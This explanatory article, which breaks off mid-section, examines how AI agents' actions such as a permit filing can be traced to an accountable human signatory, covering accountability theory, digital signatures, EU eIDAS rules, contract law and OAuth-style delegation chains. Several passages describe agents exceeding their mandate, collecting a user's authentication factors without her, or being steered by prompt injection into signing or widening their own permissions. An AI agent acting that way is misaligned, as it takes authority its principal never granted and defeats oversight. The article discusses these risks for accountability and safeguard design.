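# Tracing AI agents' actions to an accountable human signatory

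## What it takes to trace an agent's action to a person

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to take actions, such as sending a message, paying a bill or filing a form, with little step-by-step supervision. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text for its user to act on, an agent receives a goal, chooses from the software tools it has access to, checks the result and continues until it finishes the job or gets stuck. The user does not approve each step, and *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) notes that requiring less of the user's attention is part of what the product offers.

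Many of the acts that AI agents now perform used to carry a person's signature. Engineers signed drawings, treasurers signed cheques and doctors signed prescriptions, so anyone who relied on the document knew whom to go to if it was wrong. Tracing an agent's action to a person means finding the person who is accountable for it when no person performed it.

For example, a licensed engineer designs a house extension and tells a planning agent to get the building permit. The planning agent sends the structural sums to a calculation agent, then passes the drawings and results to a filing agent, which uploads them to the city's permit portal and pays the fee from the firm's account. The engineer is the principal, the person on whose behalf the agents act, though one could also say the firm is. The city also expects her to be the signatory, the named human who signs for an act and must answer for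 it. Two months later, a plan checker notices that one steel beam is too small, and the city wants to know who must answer for it.

### Why a login or a log entry is not enough

If the filing agent used the engineer's own username and password, the portal shows her name and the time of submission. It would show the same if she had checked every sheet and submitted the filing herself, if she had typed "get the permit done" and left for lunch, or if a colleague had started the agent from her desk. The entry identifies the account, but not who used it or whether the engineer reviewed the filing.

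Borrowed access of this kind is common. According to figures cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right. Another 45.6% run them on shared API keys (secret strings that let one program call another), and others let agents inherit a human's credentials. An action taken with a shared key may not be traceable even to one person's account. Otsuka and colleagues argue that when an agent replays its user's token (a signed digital record of what its holder may do), the token no longer provides the accountability it was supposed to.

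Giving each agent its own identity helps, but it isn't enough to trace an action to an accountable person. A login check verifies the agent's credential, not its instructions or its next action, so, as Otsuka and colleagues point out, a perfectly authenticated agent can still act outside its mandate a moment later. An agent also has no legal personhood, so a trail that ends at an agent has not reached anyone who can be held accountable.

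An administrator can often edit an ordinary log, which is a program's written record of what it did. The log may also record an action without the permission behind it. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a February 2026 draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was still asking industry how to make agents' logs tamper-proof and how to tie agents' actions back to a human's authorisation.

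### Traceability, accountability and liability

Traceability means that a record leads from an act to a person. A good enough filing system can provide it.

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the political scientist Bovens defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify their conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For the engineer, the forum might be a licensing board, a court or the city's building department. Bovens argues that without possible consequences, the actor is only supplying information. He also argues that transparency is not enough for accountability, because information can be public without any particular body examining it. Even a perfect log therefore provides traceability without accountability if nobody has the standing to act on it.

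Liability means that the law makes someone pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that writers frequently conflate responsibility with liability and so overlook answerability. The firm's insurer might pay for a new beam, for example, even if nobody ever works out who approved the old one. The person who has to answer for a harm may also not have caused it. According to *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), institutions sometimes designate an accountable party because of its wealth, its ability to explain or its place in a hierarchy. The paper uses Bovens's definition of accountability to derive four questions that any scheme has to settle: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. A signature on a permit application deals mainly with the first.

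Public documents about agent systems describe how actions are traced much more often than how they can be stopped or challenged. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public artifacts, 46 of them research papers and the others mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. Monitoring traces were clearly visible in 37. Six clearly showed where a person or a policy can stop the agent, and one clearly showed how users or affected people can challenge an action. Companies may have controls that these documents do not describe. But Shi and DiFranzo chose documents rich in operational detail, which makes the low numbers harder to attribute to a lack of detail in the sources.

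### The problem of many hands

The difficulty of finding the responsible person is much older than AI. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, named it the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government decision in so many ways that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. The usual replies either blame those at the top of the hierarchy or hold everyone collectively responsible. Thompson thought that both distort what responsibility means, and argued for judging individuals.

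Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, holds that a person is responsible for an outcome to the extent that their act or omission was a cause of it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Causation is hard to establish in an organisation because people are replaceable and can say that someone else would have done the same thing. If this excuse works for one person, it works for all the others, and nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary in the absence of any other act sufficient to produce the result. He also recommends describing the outcome narrowly, since a single person is very likely responsible for not checking the load on a particular beam before filing, even if no single person is responsible for the building extension being unsafe.

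*An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) challenges Thompson's early view of how deep the problem goes, arguing that claims of an "in principle" shortfall in individual responsibility are too hasty. Thompson's later essay partly agrees, holding that one can pursue individuals much further than people usually try to. But he still maintains that in large disasters the harm exceeds the sum of the individual faults. His remedy is to appoint overseers in advance, with enough knowledge and independence to correct a faulty organisation, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they fail to. He admits the irony that this adds more hands. Requiring a named signatory applies a similar idea to a single act.

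Diffusion of accountability is the state in which so many people and systems share in an act that nobody effectively answers for it. Those who might answer for the permit include the engineer, her firm, the developers of three agents, and the company behind the underlying model. Agents also change Thompson's problem in one respect. In the government offices he described, a committee could call in and question everyone involved, but three of the contributors to the permit are programs, and a licensing board cannot discipline a calculation agent. Cooper and colleagues revive a warning from 1996 that people blame the computer as if it were a moral actor and dismiss errors as unavoidable bugs, and saying "the agent got it wrong" does both.

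### How a digital signature works

Most technical proposals for restoring the link between an agent's action and a person rely on digital signatures. A signer creates a digital signature using a secret number, called the private key. Anyone with the matching public number, called the public key, can then check who signed the data and whether it has changed since. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) describes the usual procedure for creating and checking signatures.

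The signer's computer first runs the document through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. Nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same hash, or construct a file to match a given hash. Changing one digit in a beam schedule therefore changes the hash. The computer then combines the hash with the signer's private key to produce the signature. To check the signature, the recipient hashes the received file and uses the signer's public key to test whether the signature matches that hash.

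One approved method, RSA, can be worked by hand with small numbers. Multiplying the primes 3 and 11 gives 33. In this example, the public key is the pair (33, 3), the private key is the pair (33, 7), and the drawings hash to 4.

- To sign, raise 4 to the 7th power and keep the remainder after dividing by 33. That is 16,384, with remainder 16, so the signature is 16.
- To check, raise 16 to the 3rd power and again keep the remainder. That is 4,096, with remainder 4, which matches the hash.

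If someone swaps the drawings and the new file hashes to 9, the check still gives 4, not 9, so it fails. The keys work together because 3 × 7 = 21 leaves remainder 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. A forger who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can therefore work out the private key. Splitting 33 takes a second, so NIST requires a product at least 2,048 bits long, which is more than 600 decimal digits. Real systems also add safeguards that this toy example leaves out.

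A valid key pair does not identify its owner, because anyone can generate one and, in NIST's example, claim to be the President of the United States. A trusted body, the certification authority, therefore checks the owner's identity and signs a certificate that ties the public key to the owner's name. NIST requires the recipient, before accepting a signature, to have assurance of the signer's identity, the public key's validity, and the signer's possession of the private key at the time of signing. A failed signature check shows only that the signature does not verify for that data under that key, so the data may still be correct.

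Given those assurances, a successful check shows that the file is unchanged and was signed with a particular owner's private key. Computer-security specialists call this non-repudiation, meaning that the evidence is strong enough that the signer cannot credibly deny having signed. But the signer may not be a person. NIST defines a signatory as an "entity", which can be a person, an organisation, a device or a process, so a filing agent with its own key qualifies.

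In *Why Digital Signatures Are Not Signatures*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2000) notes that he had signed thousands of documents and never done the calculation himself: "I am not signing anything; my computer is." A valid signature proves that the private key was in a computer when it made the signature, but not that the key's owner saw the document or agreed to it. Malicious software can display one text and sign another, or copy the key and use it later. Schneier's remedy is a small trusted device with its own screen and keyboard, which would help establish what the signer was looking at, but not whether she read it. Agents make this problem worse, because software that works as designed may now write the document and also decide when to sign it.

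Signatures also depend on cryptography that may turn out to be weak. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell from the statement whether any signature scheme is affected. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's newer post-quantum standards, and the companies describe no immediate threat to the public. But a permit file may have to serve as evidence for decades, and an old signature proves little once anyone can forge one like it.

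### Four tests for a link between an act and a person

The claim that a person is accountable for an agent's action consists of four separate claims, and a system may satisfy some without satisfying all of them.

1. The record reliably identifies the person. A login that three colleagues share fails, and so does a certificate from a body that never checked who was applying.
2. That person granted the authority that the agent used. The engineer may have authorised the standard fee and said nothing about a surcharge for fast-track review.
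3. The record covers this very act, unaltered. Her approval of Monday's drawings is not an approval of Tuesday's, in which the calculation agent has made a beam smaller.
4. The person understood the act and could have refused it.

Cryptography can help with the first three. A certificate ties a key to a name, a signed grant can state what each agent may do, and a signature over the hash of the exact files identifies the specific act. A computer can check the results, but each depends on people doing ordinary tasks properly, such as keeping keys secret, and electronic signature law adds its own conditions.

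No computation on a key and a file can show whether the engineer looked at the beam. The fourth test follows Thompson's conditions about ignorance and compulsion, but failing it does not release the signatory from responsibility. Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent, so an engineer who signs unread drawings may well have to answer for them. Her signature is worth less to the city, though, because the city took it as a sign that somebody competent had looked.

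Whether anyone looked depends on working practice: how many filings the engineer gets in a day, whether she can see the loads, and what she risks by refusing. Adding approval prompts is a poor substitute because, as Shi and DiFranzo warn, constant requests tire people into superficial consent. They would pause the agent before consequential steps that are hard to reverse. For the permit, that means stopping the filing agent before it submits and pays, while the engineer can still send the beam back.

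## How a person's electronic signature works

The law has to define who counts as a signer and how closely that person must control the private key before the city can treat a valid digital signature on the permit drawings as the engineer's own. The European Union's 2014 eIDAS Regulation (electronic identification, authentication and trust services) does both, and its full text is on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. *eIDAS-Regulation and Digital Omnibus* (2025), a consolidated text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, includes the EU's 2024 revisions.

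The Regulation defines an electronic signature as any electronic data that a person attaches to other data, or logically associates with it, in order to sign. This legal category is wider than digital signatures. Even a name typed under an email might qualify, according to the European Commission's *eSignature FAQ*.

### From identity check to timestamp

Suppose the engineer works in an EU country and wants to use the strongest kind of signature, the qualified electronic signature. She would go through these steps:

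1. She proves her identity to a qualified trust service provider, a company that has passed an audit and appears on a national list. The provider may check her in person, through a high-assurance digital identity or a qualified certificate that she already has, or by another method that an independent assessor has confirmed.
2. The provider issues her certificate, which states when it expires and where recipients can check whether the provider has revoked it. It may show a pseudonym, if it clearly says so.
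3. Her private key goes into a qualified signature creation device, such as a smartcard. The device must keep the key secret and let her protect it reliably against use by others.
4. Her software displays the drawings.
5. She activates the key, for example by inserting the card and typing a PIN.
6. The device computes the signature from the hash of the drawings.
7. She can add a qualified timestamp, in which a trust service signs the hash together with the time from an accurate clock. EU law then presumes that the date and time are correct.

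The law does little to protect the display step. Under Annex II of the Regulation, the device must not alter the data or prevent the signatory from seeing it before she signs. But a recital (an explanatory paragraph in the preamble) in the 2014 text on EUR-Lex excludes the signing application from the device's certification, so the program that displays the beam schedule on her screen may not be certified. The law does not require the trusted screen that Schneier recommended, and the engineer can make a qualified signature without opening the file.

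The timestamp matters most when the provider revokes a certificate. Signatures made after the revocation are invalid, but earlier ones still count. If the engineer loses her card on Tuesday, a timestamp can prove that she signed the drawings on Monday. The provider has up to 24 hours after her request to publish the revocation, which takes effect on publication. Until then, a thief who has the card and knows the PIN could sign in her name.

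The city's software can check that the file is unchanged, that the certificate was qualified and valid at the time of signing, and that a qualified device made the signature. For the signature to be valid, Article 32 also requires that the signatory's control over the key met the legal standard at that time. The software can't check this from the file, because a PIN works the same way whoever types it. The city relies instead on the certified device, the audited provider, and the engineer's care with her PIN.

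### The EU's requirements for signatures and seals

Article 3(9) defines a signatory as "a natural person who creates an electronic signature". A natural person is a human being, so neither an AI agent nor a company can be a signatory under EU law, though either could under NIST's definition.

Article 26 sets four requirements for an advanced electronic signature:

- (a) it is uniquely linked to the signatory;
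- (b) it is capable of identifying the signatory;
- (c) the signatory can, with a high level of confidence, use the signature creation data (in practice the private key) under her sole control;
- (d) its link to the signed data makes any subsequent change in the data detectable.

These requirements cover the signer's identity, her control of the key and the integrity of the file, but not whether she had authority to sign or understood the drawings. Since 2024 the Regulation has provided for electronic attestations of attributes, which can certify a right or permission such as a professional licence, but an advanced signature doesn't require such an attestation.

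Sole control comes closest to a requirement about the signer's own conduct, but its wording only requires that the engineer be able to use the key under her sole control. Article 26 doesn't specify how much she must do each time the key is used to sign something, and the case for automated signing depends on that omission.

A qualified signature is an advanced signature created by a qualified device and backed by a qualified certificate. Article 25 gives it the same legal effect as a handwritten signature, and every member state must recognise it. A court may not reject a lesser signature solely because it is electronic or not qualified, but its legal effect depends on national law.

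Organisations use electronic seals instead. The technical requirements are almost the same, but the legal meaning differs.

| | Electronic signature | Electronic seal |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates it | A natural person | A legal person, such as a company |
| Control of the key (advanced level) | The signatory's sole control | The creator's control |
| Legal effect (qualified level) | Same as a handwritten signature | Presumption that the data is intact and its origin correct |

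A seal from the engineer's firm would show the city that the permit file came from the firm and has not been changed since. It would not show which employee decided to send it, or whether any employee did. If a court or authority needs to know, providers must be able to identify the person who represented the firm when it obtained the certificate, but that person may have had nothing to do with the permit. Where a transaction requires a company's qualified seal, an authorised representative's qualified signature is equally acceptable. The recital that allows this does not address whether a seal can replace a required signature.

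### Signing with a key that someone else stores

Many signers no longer hold their own keys. Elfors's *New ETSI standard allows for remote signing with identification only* describes remote signing, in which a qualified trust service provider generates the signer's private key and keeps it in secure hardware. The signer proves her identity to a separate module, which then triggers the signature. CEN's *Trustworthy Systems Supporting Server Signing*, a European standard, calls this the signature activation module and requires it to run in a tamper-protected environment. The module relies on activation data that the service collects from the signer, and is meant to ensure that only she can use the key.

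For the permit, the filing agent could send the provider the hashes of the drawings. The provider would send a request to the engineer's phone, where she would look at the drawings and authenticate herself. Her approval would produce activation data identifying her, her key and the files, and the hardware would sign only after that. The agent would never have access to the key.

EU law has accepted remote signing since 2014, provided the signatory keeps sole control. The 2024 revision made managing remote signing devices a separate regulated service. Only providers with qualified status for that service may run it, and they may copy a signer's key only for backup. Providers without that status had until 21 May 2026 to obtain it.

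Remote signing can also let one organisation display the document while another holds the key. In a 2024 blueprint for the EU Digital Identity Wallet, an app that will let residents make qualified signatures, the organisation requesting the signature shows the user the document, and the trust service provider holds the key. In the permit case, the city's portal would show the engineer her drawings. If the portal left out a sheet, her signature on the complete file would still be valid.

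The detailed rules are in *Policy and security requirements for trust service providers* (2024), a standard by ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. It allows signing with a key only in cases for which the provider has obtained the signer's consent. The December 2024 version also allows one-time keys, which the service creates for one session and then deletes. Elfors, whose employer IDnow proposed the change, gives the example of a bank customer who signs a single agreement and never returns. The customer no longer has to prove their identity once for the certificate and again for the signature.

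ETSI sets extra conditions for sessions that rely on this single identity check. Under its EU policy, the session must end within 30 minutes of the check. The signer must also approve the specific documents by an explicit action, "not just a checkbox". Examples are typing a sentence of agreement or scrolling to the end before pressing a button. These actions make it harder to sign by accident, though a person can scroll through a beam schedule without reading it. The condition also doesn't apply to a long-term key, which an engineer who signs every week would probably have.

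In July 2025, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1567* (2025) made this version of the standard the EU's reference for remote signing. It repeats that signatories must have sole control over their keys, while creators of seals need control, but not sole control. It also adds security duties for providers, including quarterly vulnerability scans and yearly staff updates on new threats. It contains no rule specific to AI agents. The regulation is already in force but applies only from 19 August 2027, to give auditors time to check providers against it.

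### Three ways for an agent to obtain a signature

#### The agent holds the person's key

The engineer could give the filing agent her smartcard and PIN, or her login to the remote signing service. The signatures would validate and carry her name. But the agent could then sign without her, and so could anyone who steered it, for example by hiding instructions in a document it reads.

A program that signs exactly the files the engineer picks can reasonably be called her tool, as Schneier's computer was his. That argument is much weaker for an agent that chooses what to sign and when, often on another company's servers. She can no longer reliably prevent other people from using the key, although sole control is supposed to guarantee that she can.

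Giving the agent its own key is more honest. ETSI's standard lists "a device or system operated by or on behalf of" a person among the possible signers, but it uses "signer" in a technical sense and doesn't settle what such a signature means in law. The agent's signature would show which program acted, but the city would still need another record linking the agent to the engineer.

#### The person activates the key for each document

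The agent can prepare everything and then wait for the user to authenticate. This satisfies sole control as long as the agent can't complete the authentication itself. Strong authentication under eIDAS combines at least two independent factors, drawn from what the user knows, what she has and what she is. An agent with access to her password manager and text messages could collect a password and a one-time code without her. A fingerprint on a separate phone would be much harder for it to supply.

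If the calculation agent changes the drawings after she has signed, the filing agent must get a new signature from her. In practice, though, she may not approve each document separately. ETSI's rules for one-time keys let a single activation cover all the documents it lists, so one approval could sign forty sheets. She would still have sole control, but that is little evidence of how much attention she gave any one sheet.

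#### A service signs under a standing instruction

*Automated Signing*, a product page from the trust service provider Evrotrust, describes a commercial service of this kind. A company's software sends in documents, and the service applies either a named person's qualified signature or the company's qualified seal, without requiring a click for each document. The company decides who has authority to sign, which systems may trigger a signature, and what the documents contain. Evrotrust checks that the certificate is active and creates the signature. The certificate's owner can suspend signing at any time.

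Once this system is running, the employer's software determines which documents carry the signatory's signature and when, and she may not know that a particular document exists. It is therefore hard to say that she alone controls the key. There is still a textual argument that the system meets the sole control requirement. Article 26 requires that the signatory *can* control the key, and she can block it. ETSI requires her consent for the cases in which the key signs, and she might consent in advance to a whole category. This argument isn't available for one-time keys that rely on a single identity check, because ETSI requires her to explicitly approve the specific documents they sign.

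Evrotrust leaves customers to assess the legal effect of automated signatures, and says the service is not meant for documents that each need individual review and consent. The engineer's drawings are such documents, because the city relies on her having reviewed them. For routine invoices, a company seal is a better fit than an employee's signature. The seal only has to be under the company's control, and it doesn't suggest that a particular person approved the invoice.

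The signing industry expects agents to sign anyway. The Cloud Signature Consortium, a nonprofit founded in 2016 with more than 80 members, writes technical standards for remote signing. In a June 2026 interview, published as Biometric Update's *Cloud Signature Consortium sees decade of work reflected in EUDI Wallet rollout*, its president, Viky Manaila, said she expects agents to generate documents and sign "low-risk documents like terms and conditions". She described the next challenge as working out how to identify and authorise such agents, and when to trust them. She also said that the EUDI Wallet would issue certificates instantly when a user needs to sign. That would remove much of the effort that used to limit how often people made qualified signatures, and agents could ask people for these signatures far more often than colleagues do.

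### Acts that bind without a signatory

Accepting terms and conditions usually requires no particular form of signature. Contract law has long allowed machines to conclude such agreements, and the rules that make them binding don't require anyone to control a signing key.

In the United States, the main text is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999, a model statute that nearly every state has adopted. It defines an electronic agent as a computer program or other automated means that someone uses to initiate an action, or to respond to electronic records, without review or action by an individual. This definition covers simple ordering software, and it also fits an AI agent well. Under section 14, the parties' electronic agents can form a contract by interacting with each other, even if no individual knew of or reviewed the agents' actions or the resulting terms. According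 to the official comment, the necessary intention comes from the programming and use of the machine.

The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 protects contracts in the same way. Nobody may deny a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent took part in forming it, so long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person who would be bound. Under both statutes, a "person" can be a company, and an electronic signature can be any sound, symbol or process that a person adopts with the intent to sign. Neither statute therefore has the EU's rule that a signatory must be human.

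The UN Commission on International Trade Law adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It has legal force only where a country enacts it. The text that UNCITRAL (2025) published with a guide for legislators goes further than the US statutes in explaining how to find the person behind an automated act. Suppose the engineer's planning agent orders a soil survey from a laboratory's sales agent at three in the morning. Under Article 5, the contract doesn't fail merely because no human reviewed it. Article 7 then attributes the order in two stages:

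- If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attribution, that procedure applies.
- Otherwise the order belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose.

The guide says this is the person with the strongest link to the action, judged objectively. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. In this case, that is probably the firm. The person does not need to know about the system's individual operations, and an unexpected result alone is not a reason to deny attribution.

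Parties could agree on a procedure that requires a named employee for large orders. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft set of standard terms for automated dealings between businesses, which the European Law Institute has not yet adopted.

Article 8, which countries may leave out, gives limited protection against unexpected results. For example, the laboratory could not rely on the planning agent's order of 10,000 soil tests for one house extension if the firm could not reasonably have expected the order and the laboratory knew, or should have known, that the firm did not expect it. An order that was merely expensive would probably still bind the firm.

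UNCITRAL separates attribution, which identifies the person behind the output, from liability, which other law determines. It considered a rule for determining a user's state of mind when a machine has acted. One suggestion, similar to the UETA comment, was to look at the system's design and the circumstances in which the user put it into operation. UNCITRAL left the rule out, so judges will have to work out what the user knew or intended in each case.

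The firm may therefore owe the laboratory its fee although no human chose the survey. A record could trace the order to the firm, and perhaps to the employee who set up the agent, even if nobody signed for it the way the city expects the engineer to sign for her drawings. These rules make contracts enforceable, but they can't supply a signatory who gives a professional's assurance, as the engineer does that the beams are strong enough. The UNCITRAL guide states that the Model Law does not prescribe how an automated system might satisfy a legal requirement written for humans, and other laws can still restrict automation.

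## How authority passes from a person through a chain of agents

The engineer can sign her drawings herself and leave the rest of the permit application to software. Her planning agent has a filing agent submit the application and pay the fee, and she may not know the filing agent exists. Before the city accepts the upload and the bank releases the fee, both need to know whether the filing agent's authority traces back to her. Each grant of authority from one party to the next is a hop, and the linked grants form a delegation chain. This chain has two hops, one from the engineer to the planning agent and one from the planning agent to the filing agent.

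### Impersonation and delegation

In impersonation, an agent uses the user's login, and the service treats the agent as the user. NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* describes a common variant, in which people run an agent on their own computer under their own account. This gives the agent broad access, and the post warns that this setup undermines non-repudiation because the agent may act without the user's full understanding or consent.

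Under delegation, the agent has its own identity and shows the service that a user authorised it to act for her. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, argues that delegation should replace impersonation. A service's log could then record both who authorised an action and which agent carried it out.

Delegation only works if the service receiving the agent's request supports it. Some agents operate websites through a browser, clicking the same buttons as a person, and South notes that it is nearly impossible to tell their actions from the user's. If the city's portal accepts only human logins, the filing agent has to impersonate the engineer at the last step, even if her firm delegated carefully until then. A proposed standard called Web Bot Auth would let agents attach a signed identity to their web requests,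 but this would identify the platform running the agent rather than the person who sent it.

### Tokens that name the user and the agent

OAuth is the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may read your calendar. If you agree, a program called an authorisation server gives the app a token for that purpose. OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693), a 2020 standard, lets a program swap one token for another and record that one party is acting for someone else.

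Each entry in such a token is called a claim. The `sub` claim (short for subject) identifies the engineer, and the `act` claim (actor) identifies the agent acting for her. When the planning agent brings in the filing agent, it asks the authorisation server for a new, narrower token. With the technical entries left out, the new token might look like this:

```
{
  "sub": "engineer-17",
  "scope": "upload-drawings pay-city-fees",
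  "act": {
    "sub": "filing-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "planning-agent" }
  }
}
```

The outer `act` claim identifies the agent acting now, and the one nested inside it identifies the agent that acted before. A third hop would add another level of nesting. Under impersonation, the token would contain only the first `sub`, so the portal would have no sign that an agent was involved.

Under RFC 8693, a service deciding whether to allow a request considers only the top-level claims and the current actor. The nested claims about earlier actors are informational. They show the portal that the planning agent took part, but the standard doesn't require the portal to check whether that agent had the authority it passed on. The portal relies on the authorisation server for that check.

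### A delegation token that the user signs

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, proposed adding a grant that the user signs herself. Their design extends OpenID Connect, a layer on top of OAuth that tells a website who is logging in. It uses three tokens:

- **The user's ID token** is the same as in an ordinary login. An OpenID provider, such as Google, issues and signs it after checking the user's login.
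- **The agent-ID token** identifies the agent. It can also describe the agent's capabilities, its limitations and its links to other systems.
- **The delegation token** authorises the agent to act for the user, who issues and signs it. It should state when it expires or where to check for revocation, and it can state the purpose and scope of the grant.

The engineer would log in to the provider, register her planning agent there, and sign the delegation token. The delegation token refers to the other two tokens, for example by including their hashes, so attaching her grant to a different agent would invalidate the signature. A service that trusts the provider can check all three.

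As Schneier pointed out, a user's key can sign a token that she never read, so South and colleagues go too far when they write that the signature ensures that she knowingly granted the listed privileges.

She may also sign something different from what she meant. People give instructions such as "get the permit done, and keep it under $500", which South and colleagues consider too imprecise to enforce. They propose having a language model translate the instruction into structured rules, mainly about which files, accounts and services the agent may use. The user would then review and correct the rules, though they accept that she may miss a subtle mistranslation. An attacker could also use prompt injection, hiding instructions in text that the model reads, to make the rules wider than she intended, and her signature on them would still be valid.

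The design also reduces privacy. The OpenID provider takes part in each login, so it can learn which services a person's agents use and build a profile of her.

### Chains of more than one agent

South and colleagues concentrate on a user who authorises one agent, and briefly discuss agents that pass limits to each other. South's later paper for the OpenID Foundation treats longer chains as a separate problem. A planning agent may split a job into parts and recruit other agents as it goes, so the service at the end has to verify the whole path back to the user. Current OAuth systems work well inside one organisation, where everybody relies on the same login server. But the permit goes from a firm to a city, so the city has to decide whether to trust tokens from the firm's server.

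South also points out that no popular protocol supports an agent that serves several people with different permissions. A `sub` claim holds one identifier, so if two engineers share a planning agent and both have asked it to work on the same building, somebody has to decide whose authority each action uses.

A format for recording longer chains comes from Nagabhushanaradhya (2025), in *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0*. Despite the version number, this is one author's proposal. Each step in an OIDC-A chain records who issued or validated it, who delegated, who received the authority, when, and with what scope. A service that receives the chain must check that:

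1. the steps are in chronological order;
2. it trusts the issuer of each step;
3. the recipient at each step is the delegator at the next;
4. no step widens the scope;
5. the agent respects any further constraints;
6. the signatures on individual steps are valid, if there are any;
7. the chain complies with the service's own policy, such as a maximum length.

These checks cover the gap that RFC 8693 leaves, but the proposal makes the chain optional. The required delegation field identifies only the most recent delegator. For the filing agent that is the planning agent, so a service that wants to trace a request back to the engineer has to require the full chain. Signatures on the individual steps are also optional. Without them, the city relies on the server that issued the final token to have recorded the whole history correctly.

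### How authority narrows along a chain

Attenuation is the rule that each hop may narrow the authority received but never widen it. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, defines an agent's effective authority as the intersection of the permissions along its chain, counting only those that have not expired. An action therefore has to be permissible under every grant in the chain. For a chain with allowed actions A₁ to Aₙ, spending limits L₁ to Lₙ and expiry times T₁ to Tₙ, the last agent has:

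- allowed actions: A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ (only the actions that appear in every grant)
- spending limit: min(L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ)
- expiry: min(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

Suppose the engineer lets her planning agent spend up to $500 until Friday at 17:00. On Thursday at 14:00, the planning agent lets the filing agent spend up to $200 of that for one hour.

| | Engineer to planning agent | Planning agent to filing agent | Filing agent's effective authority |
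|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed actions | Upload drawings, pay city fees, order surveys | Upload drawings, pay city fees | Upload drawings, pay city fees |
| Spending limit | $500 | $200 | $200 |
| Expiry | Friday 17:00 | Thursday 15:00 | Thursday 15:00 |

At 14:20 the filing agent finds that the city charges $350 with fast-track review, and tries to pay. The payment fails because the lower limit of $200 applies, although the engineer's own $500 grant would have covered it. At 15:05 even a payment of $150 would fail.

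The planning agent can fix this without asking anyone by issuing a new grant for $350, which is still within its own $500 limit. The payment then goes through. The record would correctly show that the engineer authorised up to $500 for city fees, though she may never have heard of fast-track review.

If the planning agent tried to pass on a limit of $800, an authorisation server that checks for this would refuse to issue the token. If the server issued it anyway, the intersection rule would still cap the filing agent at $500, but only if the service taking the payment checks the whole chain. A service that checks only the last grant would allow $800.

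The rule also addresses the confused deputy problem, in which a caller tricks a program with more authority than the caller has into misusing that authority. The filing agent might work for dozens of firms and have a portal account that can amend any of their applications. If it relied only on that account's permissions, another firm's planning agent could get it to change the engineer's permit. Under the intersection rule, a request from the other firm carries only that firm's authority.

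Taking the minimum doesn't keep track of totals, however. The planning agent could give $300 to the filing agent and another $300 to an agent that orders a soil survey. Each grant is below $500, but together they come to $600. Two payments of $150 would also each fit under the filing agent's $200 limit, unless the limit applies to the total. The system has to record what the agents have already spent, because a series of allowed actions can add up to something that nobody authorised. Tallam similarly criticises existing policy engines, the programs that allow or deny requests, for deciding each request independently.

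Designs also differ in where they narrow a token. With token exchange, a central server issues each narrower token, which keeps control in one place but adds a delay at every hop. South describes two other formats, Macaroons and Biscuits, that let an agent restrict a token and pass it on without contacting the issuer. This is faster, but the tokens are harder to revoke. Possession of the token also counts as proof of authority, so unless a system adds some protection, a thief with a copy can use it just as the filing agent can. NIST recommends methods that tie a token to a key, so that the sender must also prove it holds the key.

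### Inside the Human Delegation Provenance protocol

*HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) describes the Human Delegation Provenance protocol, which uses a token designed to show which human started a chain of agents. The protocol comes from Helixar, a vendor where Dalugoda works. With RFC 8693, each exchange produces a new token and requires a server that the agents can reach. An HDP token instead carries its whole history, and anyone with the right public key can verify it offline.

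The token has six parts:

- **`hdp`** is the version of the protocol.
- **`header`** contains the token's own number, its time of issue, its expiry (24 hours later by default) and the number of the session it belongs to.
- **`principal`** identifies the human. The identifier can be an email address or a code that only the issuing application understands. A display name and a credential showing that the principal is human are optional.
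- **`scope`** contains a free-text statement of what the human authorised, the sensitivity of the data, and yes-or-no entries for network egress (sending data out) and persistence. It can also list allowed tools and resources and set a maximum number of hops.
- **`chain`** has one record per hop, with its position, the agent, the time, a short summary of the action, the hop it came from, and a signature.
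- **`signature`** contains the root signature, which covers everything the human authorised.

HDP's scope has no entry for a spending limit, so the engineer's $500 limit would have to go in the free text. The hop records have no scope entry, so the planning agent could record its reduction to $200 for one hour only in its summary of the action, which no program enforces. HDP therefore records who passed the job to whom, but the authority stays the same at every hop.

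#### How the signatures link the hops

The issuer's software creates the root signature by writing the header, principal and scope, with an empty chain, in a standard form of JSON, a common text format for data, and then signing the result with the issuer's private key. The standard form matters because the same data can be written in several ways, and a different order of entries would give a different hash.

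Each hop signature covers the root signature, all earlier hops together with their signatures, and the new hop. For the permit:

- root signature S₀ = sign(header, principal, scope, empty chain)
- planning agent's hop S₁ = sign(S₀, hop 1)
- filing agent's hop S₂ = sign(S₀, hop 1 with S₁, hop 2)

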